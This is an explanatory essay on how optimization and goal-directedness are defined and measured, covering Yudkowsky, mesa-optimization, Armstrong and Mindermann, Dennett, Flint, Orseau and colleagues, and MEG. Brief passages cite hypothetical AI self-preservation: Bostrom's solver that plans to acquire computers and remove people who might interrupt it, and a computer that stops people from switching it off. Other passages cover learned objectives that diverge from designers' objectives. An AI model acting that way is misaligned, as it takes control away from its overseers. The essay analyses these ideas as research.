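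One of his examples shows that the ordering can affect how capable people are. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a very simple rule: always go next to the farthest point. Both tasks have the same possible routes, but rank them in the opposite order. Reversing the rewards doesn't change how capable AIXI is, but people rely on perceptual strategies that evolved for navigation and don't work in reverse. A tester who picks the ordering can therefore favor one contestant over another, even if both understand the task and try their best.

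### Prediction and steering

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares limit the problem to the part of intelligence they call steering. They argue that anyone can score predictions against what happens, while steering has a free parameter, its destination.

Some rules for scoring predictions reward forecasters for overstating their confidence. Suppose a forecaster is 80 percent sure that the sky will be blue. If his score is the probability he gave to the actual result, he will average 0.68 by reporting honestly and 0.8 by claiming to be certain. (The supplement gives 0.64 for honesty, which leaves out the points he gets on the other days.) If his score is the logarithm of that probability, he does best by reporting exactly 80 percent, because if he claims certainty, he receives an infinite penalty on the one day in five when he is wrong. The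 logarithm also gives the same total whether he forecasts the color of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or as two. Under this rule, skilled forecasters with the same information tend to converge on the same predictions.

Agents that are skilled at steering don't all steer toward the same outcome. Generals on opposite sides of a war, for example, may be equally good at their jobs. In another of the supplement's examples, Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, while Bob has the opposite tastes. If each of them ends up with a pineapple pizza, Alice has failed and Bob has succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect more data and computing power to correct an AI's predictions, but not to make it pursue the outcome that people want.

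Yudkowsky and Soares support this with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which they take to imply that anything that pursues outcomes efficiently is well described by a set of probabilities and a utility function. Reality constrains the probabilities, but the utility function can be anything. But a utility function can describe a mind well without being stored inside it. They allow for this when they write that a mind may do the two kinds of work only "implicitly and unconsciously", but that leaves open whether the mind holds the ordering or an observer attributes it to the mind, as the word "implicit" did in 2008.

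Scoring predictions also requires a choice, because the tester picks the questions on which forecasts are ranked for accuracy. A forecaster who is excellent on the weather and poor on share prices will beat one with the opposite strengths on some lists of questions and lose on others. Events determine only which answer to a given question was better. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that good prediction requires steering, which would make it harder to separate prediction from steering in practice.

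### Orderings inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal structure. An optimizer must search through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Under this definition, two systems could behave identically even though only one is an optimizer.

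A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Its designer did the searching. Similarly, training optimizes an image-recognition network to make few errors, but this doesn't mean that the network itself optimizes for anything. Holding a preference ordering requires slightly less than optimizing in this sense, since a system could use an ordering to choose without searching.

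Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three objectives in a trained system that match three of the four sources. The *base objective* is the standard the training process uses to select the network, and it comes from the designers. If the network is itself an optimizer, the objective it uses in its own search is the *mesa-objective*, which is a held ordering. The *behavioral objective* is the one an ideal observer would infer from the system's behavior, so it is an attributed ordering.

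They illustrate the difference with a network that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. In training, all the doors are red, so the network could learn to search for doors or for red things. Both objectives rank every training outcome the same way, so the rewards don't determine which one the network learns. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects elsewhere, the network will head for whichever its learned objective favors.

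Behavioral objectives are easy to assign but can be uninformative. Even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave exactly as it does. A mesa-objective is a substantive fact about a mechanism, but finding one requires inspecting a network's internals and recognizing an objective there. Hubinger and colleagues admit that they assume internal search gives a system a coherent objective. They don't know whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherence.

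Their co-author Joar Skalse added another distinction in *Two senses of “optimizer”*, a post from August 2019. A system can be an optimizer because it solves optimization problems, or because it pushes its surroundings in a particular direction. A program that finds the cheapest mix of ingredients for animal feed solves an optimization problem, but it doesn't push its surroundings in any direction. A simple learning agent that looks up the action with the highest estimated reward in a table does push its surroundings in a consistent direction, without running an optimization algorithm internally. The feed program ranks recipes, but we can't infer from that ranking which states of the world it would bring about. The learning agent ranks actions, and any preference over states of the world is one that an observer attributes to it.

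Skalse thinks that some arguments about AI risk slide from one sense to the other. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines software that searches so powerfully for a solution that it plans to acquire more computers and remove the people who might interrupt it. Skalse sees no reason why a better problem-solver should start acting on its surroundings. A commenter objected that every program runs on a physical machine, so it always affects the world to some extent. But affecting the world is different from pushing it in a particular direction. Skalse compares a computer that solves problems with one that also tries to stop people from switching it off, and the first may well be the better solver.

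Another commenter made a stronger objection. Training keeps modifying a network from outside, so it may produce a mere problem-solver early on and later turn it into something that acts on the world. Skalse's two computers don't answer this objection, because it doesn't require the solver to turn itself into an agent.

### Five cases

The table sorts five systems by the source of the preference ordering people normally use to judge or describe them, and by whether each system holds an ordering itself.

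| System | Usual ordering | Source | Held by the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Closeness to 20°C | The householder (user) | Only a switching point |
| Toyota Corolla | Usefulness as a car | Designers and drivers | No |
| Chess engine | Win, draw, loss | The rules of chess, through its designers | Yes, over chess positions |
| Natural selection | Reproductive success | Biologists (observers) | No |
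| Language model following a prompt | Whatever the prompt asks for | The user | Unclear |

A simple thermostat represents and uses its setting, but it does not hold a preference ordering over temperatures. It turns the heating on below 20°C and off above it, so it reacts to 5°C exactly as it reacts to 15°C, and nothing in it ranks one above the other. The householder supplies the idea that closer to 20°C is better. In an environment that Legg and Hutter use as an example, warm earns a reward of 1, hot earns 0.3 and cold earns nothing. A thermostat could do well there without representing hot as better than cold. A more elaborate controller that compared several heating schedules and picked the best would hold an ordering, even if the room ended up at the same temperature.

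The Corolla is like the bottle cap. Drivers supply the ranking by which it counts as optimized, and its designers deserve the credit for the search.

A chess engine such as Stockfish searches possible moves and scores the resulting positions, so it has a preference ordering even on the strict definition of Hubinger and colleagues. That ordering can differ from its designers', because they want it to win and its scores are only estimates of how well it is doing. If an estimate is wrong, the engine will steer toward a position that it ranks high and they would rank low. Its ordering also covers only chess positions. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes Stockfish as winning whatever moves a human makes, unless the human turns it off. Stockfish does nothing to prevent that, because the off switch is not part of any position it ranks.

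Natural selection has no designer or user, and nothing in the process represents a goal, so biologists supply the ordering. They usually rank organisms by how many copies of their genes they pass on, directly or through relatives. No ordering fits when gene variant A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A, and Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can interpret selection as optimizing while it goes around such a cycle. Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to a training process that produced humans as optimizers, but they don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. Their definition requires an optimizer to represent its objective, and it is hard to see where evolution would do this. Humans do hold objectives, and someone who decides not to have children may do very well by her own ordering but badly by the biologist's.

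A language model receives its ordering in words, the method that Legg and Hutter set aside as too demanding. If a user asks for a polite reply to a complaint, polite replies rank above rude ones, and another user can reverse the ranking. The developers supplied another ordering during training by favoring some outputs over others. The model's own ordering is harder to determine, because a polite reply is consistent with several possibilities. The model may adopt the user's ranking for as long as the conversation lasts. It may have a single lasting preference for doing what users ask, which leads it to act differently for different users. Or it may produce the kind of text that normally follows such a request without ranking any outcomes.

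### Measuring ability without an ordering

The disturbance part of Garrabrant's measure doesn't require anyone's preference ordering, because it counts shifts in the odds whether they are for better or worse. Used alone, it measures influence rather than ability. A friend who is certain to end up in the traffic jam scores as high as one who is certain to reach the right terminal, and a landslide across the airport road would also have a lot of influence.

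Yudkowsky suggests in *Optimization* that an observer could recognize alien machinery as optimized without knowing the aliens' final goals. He imagines finding flexible cables that carry huge currents without resistance at high temperatures. Such cables are an extremely good way to move electricity, whatever the electricity is for. But the observer still has to rank cables by how well they conduct, and does so by assuming that almost anyone who transports electricity would rather not waste it.

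One of the most general accounts of optimization requires an ordering but no agent. *Order-theoretic optimization*, an online essay, shares Altair's view of optimization as movement up an ordering, so it counts a ball rolling downhill as optimizing even if lower isn't better for anyone. A companion piece, *Optimizer*, warns against assuming that a system undergoing optimization must contain a part that does the optimizing. The ordering alone isn't enough to compare how strongly two processes optimize, which typically also requires something such as a probability measure or a utility function.

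A tester could instead score the drive to B under every possible ranking of the eight places and take the average. B comes first in an eighth of the rankings, second in another eighth, and so on, so its average score is 1.09 bits, the same as the average for destinations chosen by coin tosses. Every other destination has the same average, so this method cannot distinguish a friend who always reaches his chosen destination from one who drives at random.

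The tester can avoid this by giving some rankings more weight, but then he is choosing again. Or he can tell the friend the ranking before each drive, which is roughly what the rewards do in Legg and Hutter's formula. A friend who can and will drive to any of the eight places on request then scores 3 bits every time. This shows that he can satisfy any ranking a passenger gives him, but not where he would drive if he were alone.

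## Inferring a preference ordering from behavior

To find out where the friend would drive if he were alone, an observer has to watch the friend's trips and infer a preference ranking from them. Robin Hanson pointed out in the first comment on *Optimization* that an observer can explain any behavior as the optimization of some preferences unless he starts with a fairly narrow idea of which preferences are possible.

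An observer who chooses the preference ordering after seeing the result can give any rock the highest possible score for optimization power. Suppose he divides a hillside into 1,024 equal patches, sees which patch a rock is lying on, and ranks that patch above all the others. Only one patch in 1,024 is at least as good as the result, so the rock scores 10 bits, the maximum.

A better baseline solves the problem with the rock, which would almost certainly stay where it is without any optimization. But no baseline solves the problem with 30 tosses of a fair coin, an example from *Measuring Optimization Power*. Each string of heads and tails has a probability of about one in a billion, so a ranking that puts the actual string first gives the coin 30 bits of optimization power. This leaves open how anyone could know that a mind didn't want exactly that string.

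Utility functions have the same problem. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that an observer can reverse-engineer a utility function and a set of probabilities for many systems. An observer who knows that a system maximizes expected utility can therefore predict almost nothing about what it will do, unless they also limit the complexity of the utility function.

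Hanson added that, interestingly, none of this seemed to be much of a problem in practice. Yudkowsky's reply explains why.

### What an attribution has to earn

Yudkowsky answered that an observer should believe a system is optimizing when his beliefs about its preferences let him predict something in advance, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. The ranking fitted to the coin tosses fails this test because it does not help predict the 31st toss.

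In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky describes the procedure as an accounting of evidence. The observer uses some of the evidence to establish that there is an optimizer, some to work out what it wants, and some to work out how good it is at getting it. These conclusions then have to explain the rest of the evidence or, better still, predict it. If they explain more evidence than was used to reach them, Yudkowsky calls the gain an "epistemic profit".

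An observer can start with some assumptions about an optimizer's preferences. Yudkowsky told Hanson that most things people usefully describe as optimizers have preferences that stay stable for longer than people observe them. Optimizers of the same kind also tend to have similar preferences, so knowing a few humans makes it easier to infer what another one wants. For aliens or evolution, he thought that suspecting the preferences were stable would be enough to start from.

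Another commenter, Caledonian, was less comfortable with this. He wrote that people base their ideas of what an intelligent being would want on their own preferences, so anyone who speculates about alien or artificial minds has to justify the limits they put on them. The assumption that preferences are stable is modest enough to withstand this objection, at least for prediction. If a creature has gone to the same rock pool a hundred times, an observer can expect it to go there tomorrow without knowing why it goes.

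Stable preferences can look unstable, though. A reader of the same post imagined a prisoner whose jailer offers him a choice of food, water or a good book every few hours. The prisoner won't choose the same thing each time, so an observer who ranks the three items may think the prisoner's preferences are circular. The observer would do better to rank whole days by whether the prisoner has eaten, drunk and had something to read. That ranking is stable, but it takes longer to state.

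### Thirty coin tosses and thirty trips

Yudkowsky makes this precise with Minimum Message Length, a version of Occam's razor (the rule of preferring simpler explanations). Suppose one person wants to report a series of events to another in as few bits as possible. She can send a theory first and use it to shorten the report, but the theory counts toward the total. Under a good code, an event that the theory gives a probability of 1/16 takes 4 bits to report, and an event that it makes certain takes none. The *message-length criterion* lets her attribute a goal to a system only if doing so shortens the whole message.

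Suppose it takes 15 bits to say that a mind is at work and how reliably it gets what it wants. (The figure is arbitrary, but it can't be zero.) A sender can report 30 coin tosses one by one in 30 bits. If she claims instead that a mind wanted exactly this string of results, she no longer has to report the tosses, but she needs 30 bits to specify the string and 15 to posit the mind. Her message is then 45 bits long, 15 bits longer than if she had reported the tosses directly.

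Suppose a traveler sets out on 30 trips from different parts of a town with 16 equally likely destinations, and ends up at the library every time. Listing his destinations takes 4 bits per trip, or 120 in all. Positing a mind takes 15 bits and naming the library as its goal takes 4, so the message shrinks to 19 bits, 101 fewer than the list. Attributing the goal makes the message shorter from the fifth trip on, when the list would take 20 bits.

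Even if he reaches the library on only 27 trips, the sender can still save bits by giving it a probability of 90 percent and dividing the remainder equally among the other 15 places. Reporting each arrival at the library then takes about 0.15 bits, and reporting each miss takes about 7.2. The whole message comes to about 45 bits, a saving of about 75.

The sender names the traveler's goal once and uses it 30 times. She could claim that the coin wants a new string every time somebody tosses it, but then she would have to spell out each new string in full.

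### The coin that always lands heads

If the traveler always ends up at the library, the sender doesn't need to mention a mind. Saying that every trip ends at the library takes 4 bits, 15 fewer than the message that describes him as having a goal. The same applies to the rock, since "it stays put" predicts everything that "it wants to stay put" does.

Yudkowsky therefore adds a second condition: there must be no better description that makes it unnecessary to talk about optimization. His example is a coin that always comes up heads. Saying that it *wants* to come up heads is pointless because this adds no predictions.

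The traveler's desire does predict more, but this shows up only if the sender also reports his routes. Suppose each trip could follow any of eight equally likely routes, so reporting the route takes another 3 bits. Suppose also that the town keeps closing roads. The receiver has a map and a list of closures, and knows that people who want to get somewhere usually take the quickest open route. If the traveler always does so, his desire predicts both his destinations and his routes.

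| Description | Destinations (bits) | Routes (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every trip listed separately | 120 | 90 | 210 |
| "Every trip ends at the library" | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| "He wants to get to the library" | 19 | 0 | 19 |

The rule "the traveler takes the quickest open road to the library" shortens the description by leaving out his mind. It still describes goal-directed behavior, because it includes a destination and an adjustment to circumstances. But it would fit a traveler obeying a navigation device equally well, so message length can't show whether he holds the preference ordering.

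Yudkowsky thinks that goals explain a system better than mechanics do when disturbing the system makes its individual steps unpredictable, but people can still predict a narrow final outcome, such as a driver's arrival at the airport. With billiards, by contrast, an observer normally has to follow every collision to know where the balls will stop.

This depends on who is predicting, so Yudkowsky calls the condition epistemic rather than physical. He imagines a mind powerful enough to model human brains as moving parts in a machine. Such a mind might never need to think about what anyone wanted. Similarly, an engineer with a thermostat's wiring diagram might not need to think about what the thermostat wants, while a householder who has never opened the case may find it useful to think that it wants the room at 20°C.

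So knowing less about a system's workings can make a goal more useful to an observer, but knowing less about its surroundings makes the goal less useful. Without the map and the closures, the receiver can't tell which road is quickest, and knowing the traveler's goal only spares him from having to be told the destinations. Whether a system passes the test therefore depends partly on what the observer knows. This makes the criterion a good rule for when to attribute a goal but a poor definition of having one. A neurologist who finished mapping a patient's brain would no longer need the patient's desires to predict him, but the patient would still have them.

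### Subtracting the complexity of the goal

Each arrival at the library shortens the message by 4 bits, and it also counts as 4 bits of optimization power if the library ranks first among 16 places. The sender's profit is therefore the optimization power the traveler has shown, less the cost of stating the goal and positing the mind. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, built a measure of agency on a similar subtraction:

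g = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as the system's own, according to U)

agency = g − K(U)

A *policy* is a complete rule for how a system acts. U is a utility function the observer is trying out, and K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. The quantity g is close to Yudkowsky's optimization power, except that Kosoy measures how rare policies this good are, rather than outcomes.

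Subtracting the length of the utility function's description keeps contrived goals from inflating the score. A utility function that rewards only being exactly a particular table gives that table a huge g, but the function has to describe the whole table, and the length of that description cancels the gain. A chess engine still scores high because winning at chess is much easier to describe than to do. If the rules took 1,000 bits to state and only one random policy in 2^5,000 played as well as the engine, its agency would be 4,000 bits.

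The result depends on how the observer draws the random policies. Suppose he treats all sequences of actions as equally likely and considers a utility function that rewards a person only for doing exactly what that person's brain would do. This function carries a large penalty because describing the brain takes many bits, but the penalty is fixed, while every further action makes a random match less likely and raises g. After enough actions, this absurd utility function scores higher than any sensible one. Kosoy avoids this by giving simple policies more weight. If a program of a billion bits describes the brain, a random policy will match it with a probability of roughly one in 2^(1 billion), however many actions the person takes. So g can't rise much above a billion, and the penalty for the description's length cancels it.

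Kosoy also uses the measure to infer what a system wants, by weighting each possible utility function by 2^(g − K(U)). A goal's weight halves with each extra bit needed to state it and doubles with each extra bit of g. One critic worried that this would favor crude goals over real ones. An ordinary person's behavior probably does more than most policies to produce both the brain chemistry of happiness and what people would value if they thought harder about it. If the behavior serves both about equally well, brain chemistry will get more weight because it is simpler to describe.

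No program can calculate K(U) exactly in every case, so an observer would have to estimate it. K(U) also depends on the programming language. Kosoy notes that changing the language shifts her score by at most a fixed amount, whereas it can completely change which agents do well on Legg and Hutter's measure. This is an advantage for very complex systems, but the traveler has shown only about a hundred bits, and the fixed amount could easily be larger than that.

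### Rational and anti-rational agents

So far the observer has assumed that the traveler is trying to get where he ends up. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that neither behavior nor simplicity can justify such an assumption.

They divide an agent into a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behavior. The planner includes everything about how the agent reasons, including its biases. They also assume that the observer already knows what the agent will do in every situation, which makes his task as easy as possible. He only has to work out which part of this behavior comes from the reward function and which from the planner.

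Many different pairs fit the traveler:

- He wants to get to the library and chooses his routes well.
- He wants above all to stay away from the library, and always makes the worst possible choice for that purpose.
- He wants nothing, and his planner produces these trips whatever the reward is.
- He gets a reward for each thing he actually does, and takes whatever reward is on offer at each moment.

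All four produce the same 30 trips and the same future trips. Any reward function will fit any behavior, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behavior.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't rule out the silly explanations here, although it usually does, which makes most results like this harmless. A programmer can turn the library-lover into the perverse library-hater by negating the reward and having the planner reverse whatever reward it receives. This adds a few bits at most, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

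The explanation in which the traveler wants nothing is even simpler, or at least close to the simplest possible. Any planner and reward function that explain the behavior must produce it when the planner is run on the reward function, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior. The pair in which he wants nothing adds only a line or two to that description. This assumes a reasonable programming language, since a language could be designed to make any chosen pair short.

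They also argue, without claiming a proof, that the explanation people would accept is more complicated than these. One experiment found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A description of their behavior only has to include what they pay, but to separate planner from reward, an observer also has to decide how much of the price is bias and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People disagree about such questions. In one study, American and Indian subjects explained the same behavior differently, and in another, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

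Asking the person doesn't settle it either. Even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values.

The message-length criterion still holds, because it is only a test of prediction and all four explanations of the traveler predict his behavior perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the outset that the observer can predict perfectly. Their theorem limits only what the observer can infer from an ordering that predicts well.

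Yudkowsky's version of the criterion selects the library-lover over the library-hater only because of how he sets up the message. The sender states what a mind wants and how powerful it is. A mind that wants to avoid the library but arrives there 30 times out of 30 has no power, and saying so doesn't shorten the message. The format therefore already includes the assumption that minds steer toward what they want. Kosoy's measure includes it too, since almost any random policy would avoid the library more often than this mind does.

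This assumption is uncontroversial for the traveler, but it can fail for people who make systematic mistakes. Suppose his three missed trips all ended at a casino. Listing the casino in the message as his second choice takes about 4 bits and saves about 12, so the sender should list it. Her message would be the same length whether he enjoys the casino or hates himself for going there.

The difference matters when someone wants to help him. A driver who believes he loves the library will take him there, while one who believes he hates it will take him as far away as possible. The difference also matters for predicting what he would do if he became better at getting what he wants, and the argument for AI risk needs such a prediction. If a helper makes no assumptions about the planner, then whatever policy she follows, some reward function that fits everything she has seen makes her loss at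 least half the greatest possible loss.

Kosoy hopes to avoid part of the problem. She suggested that a system with enough goal-directed intelligence would have a well-defined utility function, meaning that behavior optimal for one well-fitting function would be nearly optimal for any other well-fitting function. A helper could then do the right thing without knowing which function was correct. But she came to think that her formal statement of this was false, though another version might work.

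In 2008, Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on *Optimization*, reached a view similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's. He had once thought that an AI might discover what people value by searching for a simple utility function behind the facts. By September he thought it would need at least some directions drawn from people, partly because it is hard to distinguish what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means.

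Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small number of assumptions, together with plenty of data, would be enough to infer people's preferences. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, which the paper calls *normative assumptions*.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already stated some assumptions of this kind. *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the idea of a system whose behavior people can at least sometimes predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) calls this method of prediction the *intentional stance*, a phrase Yudkowsky borrowed in 2008 to describe what his criterion allows.

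Dennett compares the intentional stance with two other strategies. From the physical stance, an observer predicts a thing's behavior from its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, he assumes that it will work as designed, so he can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on springs or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, he has to return to the physical stance. From the intentional stance, he treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

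The word "ought" rules out the library-hater. Dennett's observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and makes allowances only where he has to. He also starts with a familiar list of desires, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and needs a special explanation before he attributes a bizarre or harmful one. Attributing to a man one overriding wish that he defeats on every trip would require a very special explanation. These rules work extremely well on people, but they may be less reliable for a system with a different history.

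Dennett applies the intentional stance very widely. In his examples, a clam keeps its shell shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed, and a thermostat turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best, and thinking of lightning this way was useful for protecting a water pump.

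Daniel Dennett doesn't count his lectern as an intentional system, because attributing purposes to it adds nothing to the predictions people can already make. *The Intentional Stance* (2014), a post on the blog Specter of Reason, argues that if being an intentional system just means that people can successfully treat something as one, Dennett can't also appeal to objective limits on when they are justified in doing so.

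According to the website Geometry Matters, *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) counts a pattern in some data as real if there is a description of the data more efficient than the bit map (a list of every dot), "whether or not anybody can devise it". The site's illustration, by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, shows six images with increasing amounts of noise, each 65 KB uncompressed. The cleanest compresses to 1 KB and the next to 19 KB, while the noisiest doesn't compress at all. The amount of pattern varies by degree but doesn't depend on who is looking.

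By this test, the traveler's trips contain a real pattern even if nobody notices it, and so does the patient's behavior even after the neurologist has mapped his brain. Dennett illustrates this with a Martian who charts people's movements physically and an Earthling who predicts them from what people want. He writes that the Earthling's success would look marvelous and inexplicable to anyone without the intentional strategy, in a passage quoted on a Lancaster University page, *The intentional stance*. The Martian can trace every turn the traveler takes, but he misses that other turns would also have ended at the library.

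This answers the blog's charge well, and it makes attributed goals less dependent on the observer than Yudkowsky's word "epistemic" suggests. But a coin that always lands heads also makes a real pattern, and we don't need to attribute a desire to it. The library-lover and the library-hater describe the same real pattern in almost the same number of bits, so we can't determine which one the traveler is from the fact that the pattern is real. In *Really Real Patterns*, Millhouse proposes a stricter test based on how short a program could faithfully interpret the physical system as having the pattern. This test considers the system itself as well as its recorded behavior, so a route saved in a navigation device would count as evidence.

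## Formal tests for whether a system is goal-directed

A good test of goal-directedness has to cover changes in circumstances that the observer hasn't yet seen. For example, watching a traveler make thirty trips to a library doesn't show what he would have done if someone had moved it. Researchers have proposed several formal tests, which differ in how much they depend on how the observer chooses to describe the system.

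### Disturbing the system

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even when something disturbs it on the way. To apply the definition, an observer specifies a system, a basin, a target set and some disturbances, and checks whether the system still reaches the target. Systems can meet the definition to different degrees. It doesn't require the preference ordering or baseline that Yudkowsky's measure does, because it only divides the possible states into the target and everything else.

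One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts the guess to bring its square closer to two. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, later adjustments correct it, and the program ends with the same answer. Most software would crash or produce a wrong result after such a change.

Flint takes the basin to include every number the computer can store, but the basin of the program he prints is smaller. If someone overwrites the guess with −1, the program settles on the negative square root of two. If they overwrite it with 100, each correction overshoots by more than the last until the program fails. The limits of a basin therefore need checking even for a few lines of code.

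*Robustness* is the range of disturbances a system can absorb. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom even if someone moves it along the slope, but a barrier would stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier, so the valley, ball and robot together are more robust than the valley and ball alone.

*Duality* is how clearly an observer can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it works on. The robot and the ball are easy to separate. A tree growing to its full size has no such division, and it can grow a new trunk if someone cuts it down at the base. The robot is more vulnerable to damage, since a single wrong bit in its memory could disable it.

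A system is *retargetable* if a microscopic change could give it a different target and leave it just as good at reaching the new one. Reversing the sign of a few calculations in the robot's code could make the robot carry the ball to the highest point instead. No microscopic change would make a ball roll somewhere else. The tree is an intermediate case, because changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the genes in all its cells.

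Daniel Filan raised the bottle cap as a counterexample to some definitions of optimization. The cap keeps the water molecules in a small part of the space they could occupy, so it seems to optimize for keeping water in the bottle. Flint replies that the water starts inside and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. If someone moves a molecule outside, nothing brings it back.

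One reader objected that this reply depends on where Flint draws the basin's boundary. The reader imagined a bottle in a sealed room, with a cap that lets molecules in but not out. Stray vapor would gradually collect in the bottle, but an observer who counted only the inside of the bottle as the basin would miss this. Flint also says that a satellite is not an optimizing system, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a nudge. The reader pointed out that it does qualify if the target is wreckage on the ground, since drag will eventually bring it down. The verdict therefore depends on the observer's choice of target, even though the satellite's path stays the same.

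### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is an agent from a record of what it observed and did. They compare two types of description. A *device* description is a rule that gives the next action from what has happened so far. An *agent* description is a utility function together with a planner, which usually picks the best action for that function. The observer gives each type a prior probability of one half and applies Bayes' rule:

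P(agent | record) = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the recorded actions if the system is an agent, taken as a weighted average over all agent descriptions. M_d is the corresponding average over device descriptions. Comparing the two is close to the message-length criterion, with probabilities in place of bits.

One experiment applied the method to a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four colored balloons. It compared two kinds of description of the triangle: an agent trying to reach one of the balloons, or a device choosing each move based on its previous move and whatever was in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favored a device by more than 100 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favored an agent by about 940 to one. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a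 balloon 36 steps away, because the device descriptions fitted its route even worse.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to a different one. The odds overwhelmingly favored an agent if the observer assumed that agents can occasionally switch goals, but for the same moves they overwhelmingly favored a device if he assumed that agents keep one goal.

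The distinction is also hard to maintain for an observer with unlimited computing power. A device description can contain a planner and a goal, so it needs to be at most a fixed amount longer than the agent description. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing programs that take a long time to run. But then nearly everything may look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the time agent descriptions spend planning, so they also suggest doubling the penalty for the length of the utility function. These changes are reasonable, but the observer has to choose them, and Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective.

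A high probability of being an agent is little evidence of how a system works internally. One example is the part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that proposes moves without looking ahead. It only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than a list of its millions of numerical settings.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm, for example, would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything designed for the job, but it isn't an agent under this definition, because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The paper objects that Orseau and colleagues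 could mistake the rock for an agent because they consider only what a system actually does.

The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up in the square it chose 75 percent of the time and slips the other way 25 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. The probability of getting the cheese is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7, if the mouse chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If an experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left, or changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, a mouse that has learned about the change should start choosing left.

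The experimenter varies one effect at a time, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the mouse's decision rule changes:

P(rule | do(effect = e)) ≠ P(rule | do(effect = e′))

Here "do" means that the experimenter sets the effect himself. He then repeats the test with the mouse's choice cut off from its consequences. If the rule still responds, the mouse isn't adapting for the sake of those consequences. To distinguish ends from means, he can make getting the cheese independent of where the mouse stands. The mouse should then stop caring how slippery the ice is, which shows that it valued its position only as a way to get cheese.

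This can reveal influence that an observer might overlook. Suppose a recommendation system is rewarded for clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than for real clicks. Earlier researchers had argued that such a system would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the designers fitted the model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions and therefore the system's policy, so the system would be adapting to how it influences people.

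They prove that their procedure correctly identifies the agents and their goals under five assumptions, one of which is that every agent gets as much utility as it can in every version of the experiment. The proof therefore doesn't cover a traveler with systematic biases. It also can't help an observer tell the library-lover from the library-hater, because that assumption already excludes the hater.

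The observer also has to choose the variables and say which are *mechanisms*, such as the slipperiness of the ice or the mouse's decision rule, and which are ordinary events, such as a single step to the left. Matt MacDermott, who co-wrote the paper, later criticized this requirement with other colleagues. They showed that essentially the same mouse counts as an agent in a model that labels its mechanisms but not in one that leaves them out.

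### Predicting behavior from a utility function

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a particular utility function than by assuming it chooses at random.

Agents can be more or less competent, so the observer considers every level of success the system could have. For each level, he takes the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible, which avoids unnecessary assumptions. He then uses whichever of these policies predicts the system best:

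MEG(U, π) = max E[Σ (log q(D) − log(1/n))]

π is the system's actual policy and U is the utility function. The maximum is over the candidate policies q, the sum is over the decisions D, and n is the number of options in each decision. The average, E, is over what the system actually does.

In their version of the mouse example, the mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best candidate policy does so equally often, and the mouse scores 0.19 using natural logarithms. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that chose at random would score zero.

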